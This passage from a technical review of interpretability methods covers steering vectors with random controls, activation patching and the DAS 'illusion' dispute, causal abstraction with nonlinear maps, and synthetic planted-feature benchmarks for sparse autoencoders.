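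The other predictor was how well the two classes separate along the mean difference. In datasets that were hard to steer, the two distributions overlapped heavily. Linear discriminant analysis still separated them completely, but this is not evidence of a hidden linear representation, because Braun evaluated the classifier on its own training data, which was 1,000 activations with 4,096 coordinates each. By Cover's count, a plane can separate almost any labelling of that few points in that many dimensions.

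Braun concludes that steering fails when a single direction approximates the behaviour badly. The correlations fit this explanation, but the experiment with prompt types complicates it. Adding instructions or examples made the individual differences agree much more closely, but the vectors steered no better. This is likely because every positive prompt then began with the same added text, as did every negative one. The effect of that text appears in every difference, so it raises agreement whether or not the model represents the behaviour along one direction. Agreement helps predict which behaviours will respond to steering under a fixed prompt format, but increasing it does not necessarily improve steering.

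A shortage of training examples is unlikely to explain the failures. For most datasets, vectors from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the vector from all 500 pairs. The 150 pairs were part of the 500, but for pure noise that overlap would give a cosine similarity of only about 0.55.

### Random directions that do almost nothing

Whether an effect is specific to a vector depends on what other vectors do. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave three models a list of ten tokens and added a concept vector to the activation at one of them. The model had to name the affected position or answer "none". The concept vector was the activation for "Tell me about" followed by the concept, minus the average over many English words. As a control, they injected random vectors of the same length. These are the results with the positions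 labelled 0 to 9, in per cent:

| Model | Correct position, concept vector | Correct position, random vector | Any position, random vector | Any position, no injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 48.3 | 0.8 | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 71.6 | 6.7 | 24.9 | 30.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.2 | 0.0 | 4.6 | 6.7 |

The models reported a position no more often with random vectors than with no injection. Zou and colleagues infer that the models respond to what researchers inject, not only to the size of the disturbance. The result is good evidence that a vector's length alone does not explain the effect.

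Random vectors still had some effect. When Qwen and LLaMA named a position after a random injection, they were right about a quarter of the time, compared with a tenth of the time if their answers had been unrelated to the injection.

The comparison also favours the concept vectors. Zou and colleagues chose the layer and strength at which concept vectors worked best, then kept the 300 most successful concepts from the whole vocabulary. They used 600 random vectors without such selection. Selection can hardly explain the result for Gemma, because even the best random vector must have been right in fewer than 3% of its 300 trials on that model. For the other two models, an unselected sample of concepts would give a fairer estimate of the gap.

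### Random directions that also steer

Steering with random vectors sometimes has a large effect. *Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) looked for directions that control which language a model writes in. The method takes the 150 leading principal components of activations for parallel sentences in two languages and keeps the one that best separates the languages.

Without steering, Qwen 3.5-2B writes almost no Chinese when prompted in English. Steering from English to Chinese at layer 18 produced text in which 99.4% of characters were Chinese, while a random vector of the same length produced 2.7%. Steering in the opposite direction reduced the share of Chinese characters from 89.0% to 0.1%, while a random vector reduced it only to 86.6%. These results support the claims that the vector works and that it is specific.

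In some larger Qwen models, however, random vectors also caused substantial drift from Chinese to English. The language axis always had a stronger effect, but part of the switch to English may be a general response to disturbed activations. Someone who steered only towards English, without a random control, would attribute the whole switch to the axis.

Srivastav's results also show why steered text needs a quality check. On 200 school science questions, moderate steering made Qwen 3.5-2B reason in Chinese 98% of the time and reduced its accuracy from 92.0% to 80.5%. Most of the loss came from badly formatted answers. Strong steering produced Chinese every time but no valid answers.

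A random vector of the same length as a steering vector may not disturb the model equally. Sadeghi and Becker instead matched vectors by their side effect, the average change in next-token predictions on unrelated sentences, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. They steered LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B towards saying that they did not know the answers to trivia questions. They focused on questions to which the model gave varying wrong answers when asked repeatedly. Steering along the mean difference raised the abstention rate on these questions by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points, respectively. Random vectors with the same side effect raised it by 7, 9 and 1 points.

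The same control also showed that part of the pattern was not specific to the vector. Steering affected uncertain errors much more than confident ones, but so did stronger pushes along random directions. Uncertain answers seem to change easily under any disturbance, so this difference does not show that the vector represents a lack of knowledge. The model had also already abstained on between 68% and 92% of the questions used as examples of "unknown", so the vector may represent that the model is about to abstain more than that it lacks the knowledge.

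### The best probe is often a poor steering vector

Researchers often reuse a probe's direction for steering. Sadeghi and Becker compared the two uses along a family of directions,

$$w_\lambda\propto(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}(\mu^{+}-\mu^{-}),$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance within each class. A small $\lambda$ corrects strongly for covariance, and a very large one gives the plain mean difference. They expressed $\lambda$ in units of $\tau$, the average variance per coordinate, and compared all steering effects at the same side effect.

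For truthfulness and sentiment, probes worked best near $\lambda=\tau$, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the plain mean difference. Steering worked best much closer to the mean difference, between $10\tau$ and $316\tau$. Across ten layers in each model, the best range for steering matched the best range for probing or was closer to the mean difference in 59 of 60 cases. For truthfulness, the best probe shifted the model's preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as the mean difference did.

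The earlier example of why probes tilt also shows why this happens. There, the truth direction $t$ and an unrelated feature $f$ had a cosine of 0.6, and the best probe was $w=(t-0.6f)/0.8$. Adding $w$ to an activation adds 1.25 units of $t$ and removes 0.75 units of $f$. The $f$ term is harmless when the probe is used to read truth, but in steering it causes an unwanted change in $f$.

The best probe differs from the mean difference almost by construction. Which direction steers best is an empirical result, and a less stable one. For sentiment, an intermediate direction steered 27% to 56% more strongly than the mean difference. When Sadeghi and Becker used the same texts for probing and steering, this advantage disappeared in two models and shrank in the third. Srivastav also found a direction that worked better than the mean difference, in this case for switching Qwen from English to Chinese.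 With pushes of equal relative size, the principal component caused the switch in 24.5% of cases and the mean difference in 11.2%.

If steering along a probe's direction has only a weak effect, that is poor evidence that the model does not use the concept, because the probe's direction may differ from the one along which the concept changes.

### Does the model use the direction?

A steering vector can work by putting the model into a state that ordinary text never produces. Zou and colleagues injected vectors three to six times as long as the activations they changed. The experiment shows how the models respond to such a large disturbance, but not that they use the same directions when they read or write about the concepts.

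Smaller pushes are more informative. Srivastav measured the strength of a push in multiples of the average gap between the two languages along the axis. The switch from English to Chinese described above took a push of five gaps. But when Qwen 3.5-2B was writing in Spanish, a push of one gap at layer 20 switched it completely to Chinese, with little repetition. A difference of that size occurs naturally between Spanish and Chinese text, so this is better evidence that the model uses information along the axis.

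Srivastav also removed the axis by setting the activation's coordinate along it to the average over both languages. In early and middle layers of Qwen 3.5-2B, this barely changed the amount of Chinese in replies to Chinese prompts. At layer 24, the last layer, it reduced the share of Chinese characters from 89.0% to 17.6%. The model therefore depends on something along the axis at that layer. Srivastav interprets the switch to English as a fallback and does not claim that the axis is the model's only representation of language. Removing other directions with similar variance at the same layer would show how much of the switch is specific to the language axis.

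## Can causal tests find a mechanism that the model does not use?

Steering changes an activation by an amount the researcher chooses, so it can put a model into a state the model never reaches on its own. Activation patching instead copies a value the model computed in one run into another run. Patching is the usual response to the concern that a probe may read information that does not affect the output.

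*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains the method with two landmarks. The researcher runs a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completes with "Paris", and stores the activation of one component. The researcher then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" and replaces that component's activation with the stored one. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component matters for recalling where landmarks are.

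Researchers can also patch a single direction. Let $v$ be a unit vector, $h$ the activation in the current run and $h'$ the activation in the other run. The patch is

$$h\leftarrow h+(v\cdot h'-v\cdot h)\,v,$$

which gives $h$ the other run's coordinate along $v$ and leaves everything perpendicular to $v$ alone. If the model then behaves as if a concept had changed, it is tempting to conclude that the model stores the concept along $v$. Makelov, Lange and Nanda show that this doesn't follow.

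### A patch through a silent unit

Their example is a network that takes a number $x$, computes three hidden values $h=(x,0,x)$, and outputs $2h_2+h_3$, which always equals $x$. The first hidden unit is disconnected from the output. The second could affect the output but is zero for every input, and the third carries $x$ to the output.

Patching the third unit from a run with input $x'$ changes the output to $x'$, as expected. But so does patching along $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, which leaves the third unit alone. The patched activation is

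$$\left(\frac{x+x'}{2},\;\frac{x'-x}{2},\;x\right),$$

and the output is $(x'-x)+x=x'$. With $x=1$ and $x'=5$, the hidden values become $(3,2,1)$ and the output is 5.

Patching either of the first two units alone would not change the output, because the output does not depend on the first unit and the second is zero in both runs. The combined patch changes the output because the first unit differs between the runs, and the patch writes part of that difference into the second. The second unit is never 2 in a normal run, so the network never produces the patched activation, even though both original activations came from real runs.

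### The same effect in GPT-2

GPT-2 completes "Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Earlier work found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later heads use this signal to pick the other name.

Makelov and colleagues searched two places for a direction that carries the signal. One was the residual stream after layer 8, the running sum to which every layer adds its output. The other was the hidden units of layer 8's MLP, a block that processes each token separately and seemed to contribute little to this task. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction by gradient descent so that patching along it changes the answer.

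The MLP has 3,072 hidden units but adds only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activations cannot affect anything later. The researchers removed the part of the MLP direction that lies in these dimensions and patched along the rest. For the residual stream direction, they removed the part that the three main name-choosing heads don't read. The table gives the average reduction in the gap between the correct name's logit and the wrong name's. At 100% the two logits are equal, and above 100% the wrong name has the higher logit.

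| What the patch replaces | MLP, layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, most of the effect depends on a part of the direction that cannot influence the output by itself. Patching the whole layer slightly strengthens the correct answer. The test sentences used new names, objects and wording, so memorised names don't explain the result.

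In a further experiment, the researchers trained a direction in the hidden units of an MLP with random weights, patched along it, and added the resulting change to the real layer's output. The effect was even stronger than with the trained weights. DAS would therefore have found such a direction whatever layer 8 had learned, so the direction is a method artifact if it is taken as evidence that this MLP learned to carry the signal. Makelov and colleagues expect the same in most MLPs between two components that communicate through the residual stream.

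They found a related problem with editing facts. A method called ROME changes a fact, such as the city where a landmark stands, by adding a rank-one matrix to an MLP's output weights. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, interventions along a single direction closely approximated ROME's edits. These interventions almost completely stopped working without their disconnected part. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the layer stored the fact. This would explain an earlier finding that such edits work even in layers that do not seem to store the fact.

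### The reply from the developers of DAS

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They see these directions as facts about the geometry of the network's representations.

They start with the three-unit network and apply the same check to the third unit, the direction that both sides accept. Removing the disconnected part of $(0,0,1)$ leaves $(0,\,0.4,\,0.2)$. With $x=1$ and $x'=5$, they calculate that patching with this vector moves the output only to 1.8, which is 20% of the full effect. The check would therefore reject this direction too.

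However, the 20% comes from using a vector that is too short. The patching formula requires a unit vector, but this one has length 0.45. Rescaled to length 1, it moves the output all the way to 5. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make the loss larger, but the arithmetic gives no loss.

Even with the correction, the check can't separate directions in this network. The connected part of $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ also points along $(0,2,1)$, so after rescaling it passes too. The output is a single number, so there is only one connected direction for any patch to use. The output of GPT-2's MLP has 768 coordinates, so the check can separate directions there.

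Makelov and colleagues point out another reason why the small network cannot settle the dispute. Rotating the coordinates of its hidden layer can make $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ the axis that carries the signal, with one of the other two axes disconnected and the other silent. The network's behaviour gives no reason to prefer the original coordinates. In GPT-2, a rotation like this would have to mix the MLP's units with the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues treat these as separate because different components of a transformer seem to do different jobs.

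Wu and colleagues also argue that the effect in GPT-2 is too small to mislead anyone. Patching along the MLP direction changed the model's answer to the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the residual stream. They read the 4.2% as a failure to find any structure. They add that the logit measure can suggest a large effect even when the model's answer stays the same. For example, a patch that lowers the probability of the correct name from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the logit gap but does not change the answer.

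Makelov and colleagues defend the logit measure by arguing that several heads write the signal, so a single component that removes nearly half of the gap matters. That seems fair for a claim about partial contributions. But this direction would not have misled a researcher who required most answers to switch.

In a separate experiment on facts, the patches did switch many answers, for example from Paris to Rome. Wu and colleagues object that the researchers trained and tested each direction on a single pair of facts. Such a direction only has to make the model return one fixed answer.

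It remains unclear whether layer 8's MLP takes no part in the task or contains two subspaces that both carry the signal and cancel each other out. In either case, patching the whole layer would have little effect, while patching one subspace within it would change the output. Makelov and colleagues think cancellation is less likely, partly because it would have to happen in almost every MLP between communicating components. Méloux and colleagues see the dispute as one about goals, since a direction that predicts and controls behaviour can be useful even if it misdescribes the mechanism.

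The two sides agree about the residual stream. Wu and colleagues reproduced the main result there, with 70% of answers switching, and Makelov and colleagues recommend patching there because everything the model computes at a token position has to pass through it.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction extends patching from one variable to a whole algorithm. Suppose the task is to take two pairs of items, $(a,b)$ and $(c,d)$, and output "true" if the items match in both pairs or in neither. One candidate algorithm first computes whether $a=b$ and whether $c=d$, then compares the two answers.

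To test whether a network implements this algorithm, a researcher needs an alignment map, an invertible function $\varphi$ that rewrites an activation in new coordinates, with some assigned to each variable. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies the coordinates for "$a=b$" from the first run into the second, applies $\varphi^{-1}$, and finishes the second run. Making the same swap in the algorithm gives the predicted answer. For instance, if both pairs match in the second input and the swap brings in "$a\neq b$", the answer should change from yes to no. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the network's answer matches the algorithm's.

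In DAS, $\varphi$ is an orthogonal matrix, meaning a rotation or reflection. The general definition allows any invertible function. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with this freedom, any algorithm that solves a task matches any network that solves it, with perfect accuracy. Besides success at the task, the theorem needs four assumptions:

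- The possible inputs can be listed, as finite strings of text can.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables, with at least one spare unit per layer.

The proof relies on different inputs producing different activations. The map can therefore act as a lookup table that identifies the input from its activation, runs the algorithm and writes the variable's value into one coordinate. After a swap, $\varphi^{-1}$ can return an activation that later layers will turn into the algorithm's answer, so the map performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

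Sutter and colleagues also tested whether training can find such maps, using invertible neural networks for $\varphi$. On a small network trained on the equality task, nonlinear maps worked almost perfectly in every layer, while linear maps worked much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones. The linear results alone might suggest that the variables are in the early layers. Nonlinear maps exceeded 80% accuracy even on an untrained network. But for an algorithm that begins by copying the first item, accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Further experiments suggest that the maps were too small for this case, so training may not find a perfect map even when one exists.

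The language experiments used the task with the two names and Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters. The algorithm had one variable, the order in which the names occur. Nonlinear maps reached 100% accuracy on untrained models of every size. They also aligned the algorithm, less accurately, with the trained 31M and 70M models, which never learned the task. The problem therefore also occurs in cases the theorem doesn't cover, since the theorem assumes that the network solves the task.

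The maps did fail when the test sentences contained names that were absent from training. Similarly, some probes succeed on new sentences by recognising familiar words, and the remedy in both cases is to keep the names in the training and test sets separate. This check is necessary but not sufficient, because the MLP direction in GPT-2 also worked on new names, and DAS could find such a direction with random weights.

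### Why a linear map needs its own defence

The proof no longer works if $\varphi$ must be linear, but this requirement assumes that the network stores the algorithm's variables linearly. If a linear map then fails, the network may lack the variable or may store it nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some networks store variables nonlinearly, including recurrent networks that store sequences. Restricting the map can therefore hide a real mechanism, but a more flexible map can itself supply a mechanism that the network lacks. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how flexible the map should be, and the older debate about how powerful a probe should be did not produce one either.

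A successful linear map isn't conclusive either, because the direction in the random MLP was a single line, which is as simple as a linear map can be.

The best support for linear maps in these experiments comes from tracking Pythia-410M through training. The model began to learn the task at around step 3,000. The linear map's accuracy roughly followed the model's own performance, whereas an eight-layer nonlinear map was nearly perfect from the start. The linear map's accuracy therefore depends on something the model learned. Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear hypothesis but say they cannot justify this formally. The linear map also sometimes scored higher than the model, so it may have learned part of the task too.

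One practical check is to fit the same type of map to untrained copies of the network and report the accuracy for both the trained and untrained networks. A large gap would show that the result depends on training, but not that the proposed algorithm is the only one that fits.

### Many circuits for one behaviour

More than one algorithm can fit a network perfectly even when the map between algorithm and network is simple. Méloux and colleagues found 85 sub-networks that each compute XOR in a small XOR network, and they also tested that network with interchange interventions. They tried only two candidate algorithms and searched directly for groups of hidden units that could hold the intermediate variables. Both algorithms reached perfect accuracy, in a total of 159 different placements.

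For networks trained on a single logic gate, widening the two hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of circuit explanations from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of perfect placements from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one circuit explanation.

Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They could search only its last few layers, which had three units each, and found 3,209 circuits that reproduced this part of the computation.

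These counts probably exaggerate how much the explanations differ, because a circuit with one harmless extra connection counts as a new circuit. But selecting for sparsity still left more than one explanation. Flexible maps also seem unlikely to account for all the differences, since in the XOR result two different algorithms were compatible with a perfect score under interchange interventions.

### Weak evidence or several pathways?

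*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two reasons why incompatible explanations can pass the same tests. One is underspecification, where the evidence is too weak to choose between them. The other is overdetermination, where the network has several pathways, each of which is enough to produce the behaviour.

The two-name task can illustrate weak evidence. Suppose a direction in GPT-2 stores either the *position* of the repeated name or its *identity*. While the model reads "Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", a researcher replaces the direction's value with its value from another sentence.

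| Sentence that supplies the value | Answer if the direction stores position | Answer if it stores identity |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a book to" | John | John |
| "John and Mary went to the store, John gave a book to" | John | Mary |

A few swaps with sentences like the one in the second row would separate the two explanations, but swaps with sentences like the one in the first row would not, however many were run. Makelov and colleagues used the second type to evaluate their directions. When explanations differ in more ways than anyone can test, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends restricting which explanations are allowed, for example by limiting the capacity of a probe or map. Like linearity, this restriction is an assumption that researchers should report.

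Restricting the explanations doesn't help when a network has several pathways. In the earlier example, units $A$ and $B$ both copy the input, and the output is "$A$ or $B$". A preference for small explanations would favour naming just one unit, although the network uses both. Removing one unit at a time is also misleading, because neither seems to matter. When the input is 1, setting both units to zero changes the output and reveals the redundancy.

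Large language models have backups of this kind. Researchers have found that later components can compensate when an earlier one is removed, which they call the hydra effect. Intervening on several components at once can detect such backups, but a hundred components already form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. A backup may also be active only for certain prompts, so nobody knows in advance which intervention would expose it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore recommends reporting all the explanations that pass the tests, instead of only the one the method happened to return.

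## What can data with planted features show about a method?

A result can beat every null model and still be consistent with several descriptions of the trained model. Suppose an erasure procedure runs for six rounds on a trained network but stops immediately on a random one. The procedure has found something in the trained network, but the concept might take up one dimension, two or ten.

Synthetic data can help separate these possibilities. The experimenter plants known features, generates activations from them, and looks at what the method returns. The experimenter can use a null model to test the case with no planted features, and planted data to test the other cases one at a time.

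### Calibrating a method

To find out which numbers of dimensions could have produced the six rounds, a researcher can proceed as follows:

1. Choose the candidate truths, here one, two and ten dimensions.
2. For each candidate, generate activations with the same sample size, number of coordinates and covariance as the real data.
3. Adjust the strength of the planted signal until a first probe is about as accurate on the synthetic data as on the real data.
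4. Run the whole pipeline many times on fresh draws, including any tuning and the stopping rule.
5. Check how often each candidate leads to six rounds.

The outcome might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Planted dimensions | Rounds in the middle 95 of 100 runs | Runs with exactly six rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 to 8 | 25 |
| 2 | 5 to 11 | 10 |
| 10 | 14 to 23 | 0 |

Six rounds would then practically rule out ten dimensions but only weakly favor one over two, multiplying the odds of one against two by 25/10, or 2.5. A researcher who read the number of rounds as the number of dimensions would report six, which is not one of the candidates. An overcount this large is plausible, since the erasure procedure discussed earlier averaged 5.75 rounds on a planted angle that one round should have removed.

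If every candidate gives the same result, the method cannot tell them apart. For example, the mean difference always returns one direction. Sometimes algebra can replace the simulation, as with the earlier formula for the cosine between two noisy estimates of a single direction.

Calibration can only rule out candidates that somebody thought to plant. For example, a concept stored along a curve might also produce six rounds, and the table above would not show this.

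### Known answers in real activations

Matching the covariance, as in the second step, can leave a comparison unable to detect anything. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, describes activations from Qwen2.5-7B in which a single coordinate dominates the variance. Random directions drawn with the same covariance nearly all pointed along that coordinate, and the 95th percentile of the cosine between two of them was 0.995. Compared with such directions, every direction looks typical.

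One measure of the problem is the participation ratio,

$$PR=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2},$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal axis. It equals $n$ if $n$ axes share the variance equally, and it is close to 1 if one axis has nearly all of it. For the Qwen activations it was 1.0. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation raised it to 39.

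Researchers can also calibrate a method on real activations if they know the correct answer for some of them. Reblitz-Richardson asked whether the direction for refusing a request lies in a three-dimensional subspace for moral content. The score is the length of a unit direction's projection onto the subspace, so it is 1 for a direction inside the subspace and 0 for a perpendicular one. The positive control was a set of moral directions that were not used to fit the subspace. At the last token before OLMo-3-7B-Instruct's reply, these directions scored 0.40 to 0.47, below the 95th percentile of 0.557 for random directions with matched covariance.

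Moral directions also score low at that token, so a low score for refusal there would not be evidence that refusal is separate from morality. The participation ratio at that token was 14.7. In a space with about 14.7 equal dimensions, a random direction has on average 3/14.7 of its squared length in any three-dimensional subspace, which gives a typical score of $\sqrt{3/14.7}\approx0.45$. The test worked at other tokens, where the activations varied in more dimensions. These results come from one research programme, which established each problem on only one or two models, but the check takes little effort.

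### The 3,200-feature experiment

Nobody has a complete list of a language model's features, so researchers who want a positive control for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) plant known features in synthetic data. Korznikov and colleagues, who also tested the frozen baselines described earlier, used 3,200 random unit vectors in 100 dimensions as the features. Each synthetic activation was a sum of about 20 of them, with random coefficients near 1. In one version, every feature was active equally often. In the other, frequencies ranged from about 6% of activations down to one in 316,000, because latents in real SAEs also differ widely in how often they fire.

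They trained TopK, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and JumpReLU SAEs, each with 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, the correct values. In a JumpReLU SAE, each latent has its own learned threshold for firing. They measured recovery by each planted feature's highest cosine with any dictionary vector.

With equal feature frequencies, the BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the planted features. Only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any dictionary vector in the BatchTopK SAE. The TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features. With varied frequencies, all four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered between 7% and 9%, so explained variance did not reflect the difference in recovery.

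The TopK result is also a positive control, showing that the data contain enough information to recover the features, at least when they are equally common. The other three SAEs therefore failed at a task that was possible. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that fixing the number of active latents limits the alternative solutions that training can find. TopK succeeded even though the true number of active features is not fixed in these data but varies around 20, with a standard deviation of about 4.5.

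The recovery rates count rare and common features equally. In the version with varied frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all occurrences, and the most common 43% for almost 99%. The SAEs recovered mostly the common features. The TopK SAE missed more than half of the features, but those features hardly ever occur. The other three SAEs failed much more seriously, because the features they missed make up nearly half of all occurrences.

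These data also have unusually many active features for their number of dimensions. If an SAE projects an activation onto the exact direction of one planted feature, the other active features add noise with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{20/100}\approx0.45$. The projection is typically about 1 for an active feature, but noise alone will push it above 1 for about 40 of the roughly 3,180 inactive features. Even an SAE with the correct dictionary would struggle to pick out the 20 active features this way. In the same study's SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, about 160 latents were active in 2,304 dimensions. If that is close to the number of active features, the noise in the real model is about 0.26.

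### How the matching rule affects recovery

Plascencia planted 256 features in 64 dimensions, with about eight active at a time, and trained SAEs with the standard penalty. After the 200 runs mentioned earlier, Plascencia did 3,300 more, covering all 165 planned settings, with the more usual procedure of training on small random batches. Again, no SAE recovered all the features and none merged two of them. In a third of these runs the SAE had only 128 latents, so it could not have recovered all 256 features. Doubling the training made no difference in the setting where Plascencia tried it.

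The strict criterion required every feature to have its own dictionary vector with a cosine of at least 0.95. Among the original runs with 256 latents, the most successful setting had about 23 features at 0.90 or above but only about one at 0.95. The recovery rate is therefore about 9% at the lower threshold and below 1% at the higher one. Shi and colleagues likewise note that recovery percentages depend on the rule for matching latents to features, so rates from different studies are hard to compare.

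Plascencia also cites theoretical work suggesting that sparse coding can recover such features in principle. The experiment measures what this kind of SAE finds after training.

### SynthSAEBench

*SynthSAEBench* uses larger and more realistic data. It plants 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, as random unit vectors adjusted slightly to reduce their overlap. For each activation, the generator first draws a normally distributed number $g_i$ for every feature, with weak correlations between features. Feature $i$ becomes active if

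$$g_i>\Phi^{-1}(1-p_i),$$

where $p_i$ is its intended frequency and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The frequencies range from 0.4, which gives a threshold of 0.25, to 0.0005, which gives 3.29.

The generator then arranges 10,880 of the features in a hierarchy of 128 trees, with four children per feature and three levels below the root. It switches off any child whose parent is inactive and keeps at most one of four siblings active. For example, a "dog" feature can be active only when "animal" is, and never together with "bird". A child's coefficient also grows with its parent's. Finally, the generator adds up the active features, about 34 on average, and a constant vector.

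The standard SAE for the benchmark has 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer latents than the model has features. The benchmark measures recovery in three ways:

- The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each latent with a different feature so that the total absolute cosine is as large as possible, and averages the cosines.
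- Uniqueness is the number of different features that are the best match for some latent, divided by the number of latents.
- The F1 score treats each latent as a detector for its best-matching feature.

These can disagree. Absorption, for example, can lower a latent's F1 without changing its cosine.

Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and F1, although their reconstruction was poor. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs scored nearly the same. The highest average F1 for any SAE was about 0.88, while logistic probes trained with labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. The labels and a threshold tuned for each feature gave the probes an advantage, but their success shows that a linear classifier can detect these features almost perfectly, so the SAEs' errors don't come from missing information.

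### How Matching Pursuit fits noise

Matching Pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction but did poorly on MCC and F1. An ordinary SAE chooses all its active latents in one step. A Matching Pursuit SAE finds the dictionary vector that best matches the activation, subtracts its contribution, and repeats the process on the remainder, for $k$ steps in total.

*SynthSAEBench* varied the number of dimensions between 256 and 1,536 while keeping the same features. With fewer dimensions, the features overlap more and are harder to tell apart. As the overlap increased, the Matching Pursuit SAE explained more of the variance, but its MCC and F1 fell. The other SAEs explained less of the variance. The paper concludes that Matching Pursuit improves its reconstruction by fitting the noise from overlapping features.

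This requires little learning, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the dictionary consists of 4,096 random vectors and the target is pure noise. In 256 dimensions, the best-matching vector has a cosine of about 0.23 with the target, so subtracting the target's projection onto it removes about 5% of the squared length. Twenty-five such steps remove well over half. In 1,536 dimensions, each step removes less than 1%, and 25 steps remove about a fifth. With real activations, a researcher would see only the better reconstruction and might conclude that the dictionary was better.

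### An audit of the benchmarks

Planted features also let researchers test the metrics they use to judge SAEs on real models. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on the data from *SynthSAEBench*, using five architectures at seven levels of sparsity, and scored them with synthetic versions of three metrics from SAEBench. A good metric should rank the SAEs in roughly the same order as MCC or F1.

One metric was sparse probing, described earlier. The other two remove latents and measure the effect on probes:

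- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) trains a probe for each of several related classes, such as professions. It removes the $N$ latents that matter most to one probe and measures how much more that probe suffers than the others.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) trains a probe on biased data, for example with only male doctors. It removes the $N$ latents most associated with the unwanted attribute, here being male, and measures how much of the bias disappears.

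Chanin added SAEs of known quality at both extremes. The best was a perfect oracle, which had the 4,096 most common planted features as its dictionary and always returned their exact coefficients, so its MCC and F1 were both 1. The worst were SAEs with random weights and one with its dictionary vectors shuffled among the latents. Chanin used tasks about the rarer features, which the SAEs had no room for, as a negative control.

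This table gives the rank correlation with MCC across the 35 trained SAEs:

| Metric | Tasks about common features | Tasks about rare features (negative control) |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| Sparse probing, 16 latents | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| TPP, 10 latents removed | −0.03 | 0.42 |
| TPP, 500 latents removed | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.65 | not possible |
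| SCR, 500 latents removed | −0.64 | not possible |

At its usual setting of ten latents, TPP was unrelated to MCC. At both settings, it tracked quality better on the features that the SAEs were not expected to learn. SCR gave higher scores to worse SAEs when it removed 500 latents.

With ten latents removed, SCR had a correlation of 0.65 but ranked the perfect oracle below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. A correlation among imperfect SAEs would not have revealed this misranking. It possibly occurs because the oracle represents the unwanted attribute in very few latents, so removing ten also removes information that the probe uses. That would also fit the negative correlation with 500 latents removed.

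Chanin repeated the shuffled-dictionary test on a real SAE for Gemma-2-2B. Sparse probing with five latents scored 0.858 before the shuffle and 0.857 after it, and the score for automatic descriptions stayed at 0.790. Neither metric uses the dictionary vectors, so neither can detect a wrong dictionary. The causal editing score fell from 0.697 to 0.290, and TPP and SCR fell to about zero. TPP and SCR can therefore detect a badly broken SAE, although they did not rank working SAEs well.

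Results from training on Gemma support the same conclusion. With 500 latents removed, TPP and SCR scores both got worse as training went on, which would imply that an SAE is best early in training. Chanin recommends using neither metric.

Sparse probing passed, with reservations. With 16 latents, nearly every trained SAE scored above 0.99 on single common features, so the metric could hardly distinguish between SAEs whose MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Its negative control also depended on the data: the correlation on rare features rose to about 0.7 in two variants of the synthetic data, one with more frequent features and one with more variable coefficients.

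Some of the audit's evidence is weak. SCR's correlation with MCC ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 across variants of the data, and Chanin counts this against the metric. But each new variant had only five trained SAEs, and the rank correlation between two unrelated orderings of five items has a standard deviation of 0.5. The oracle's low rank and the negative correlation at 500 latents are better reasons to distrust SCR. The audit also couldn't use planted features to check automatic descriptions or causal editing, which need real text or a real language model.

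### The objection that real features may differ

All these generators assume that activations are sparse sums of fixed directions. Real models may store some features along curves, or combine them in ways that nobody has thought to simulate. An SAE's score on planted features might then be only weakly related to its performance on a language model.

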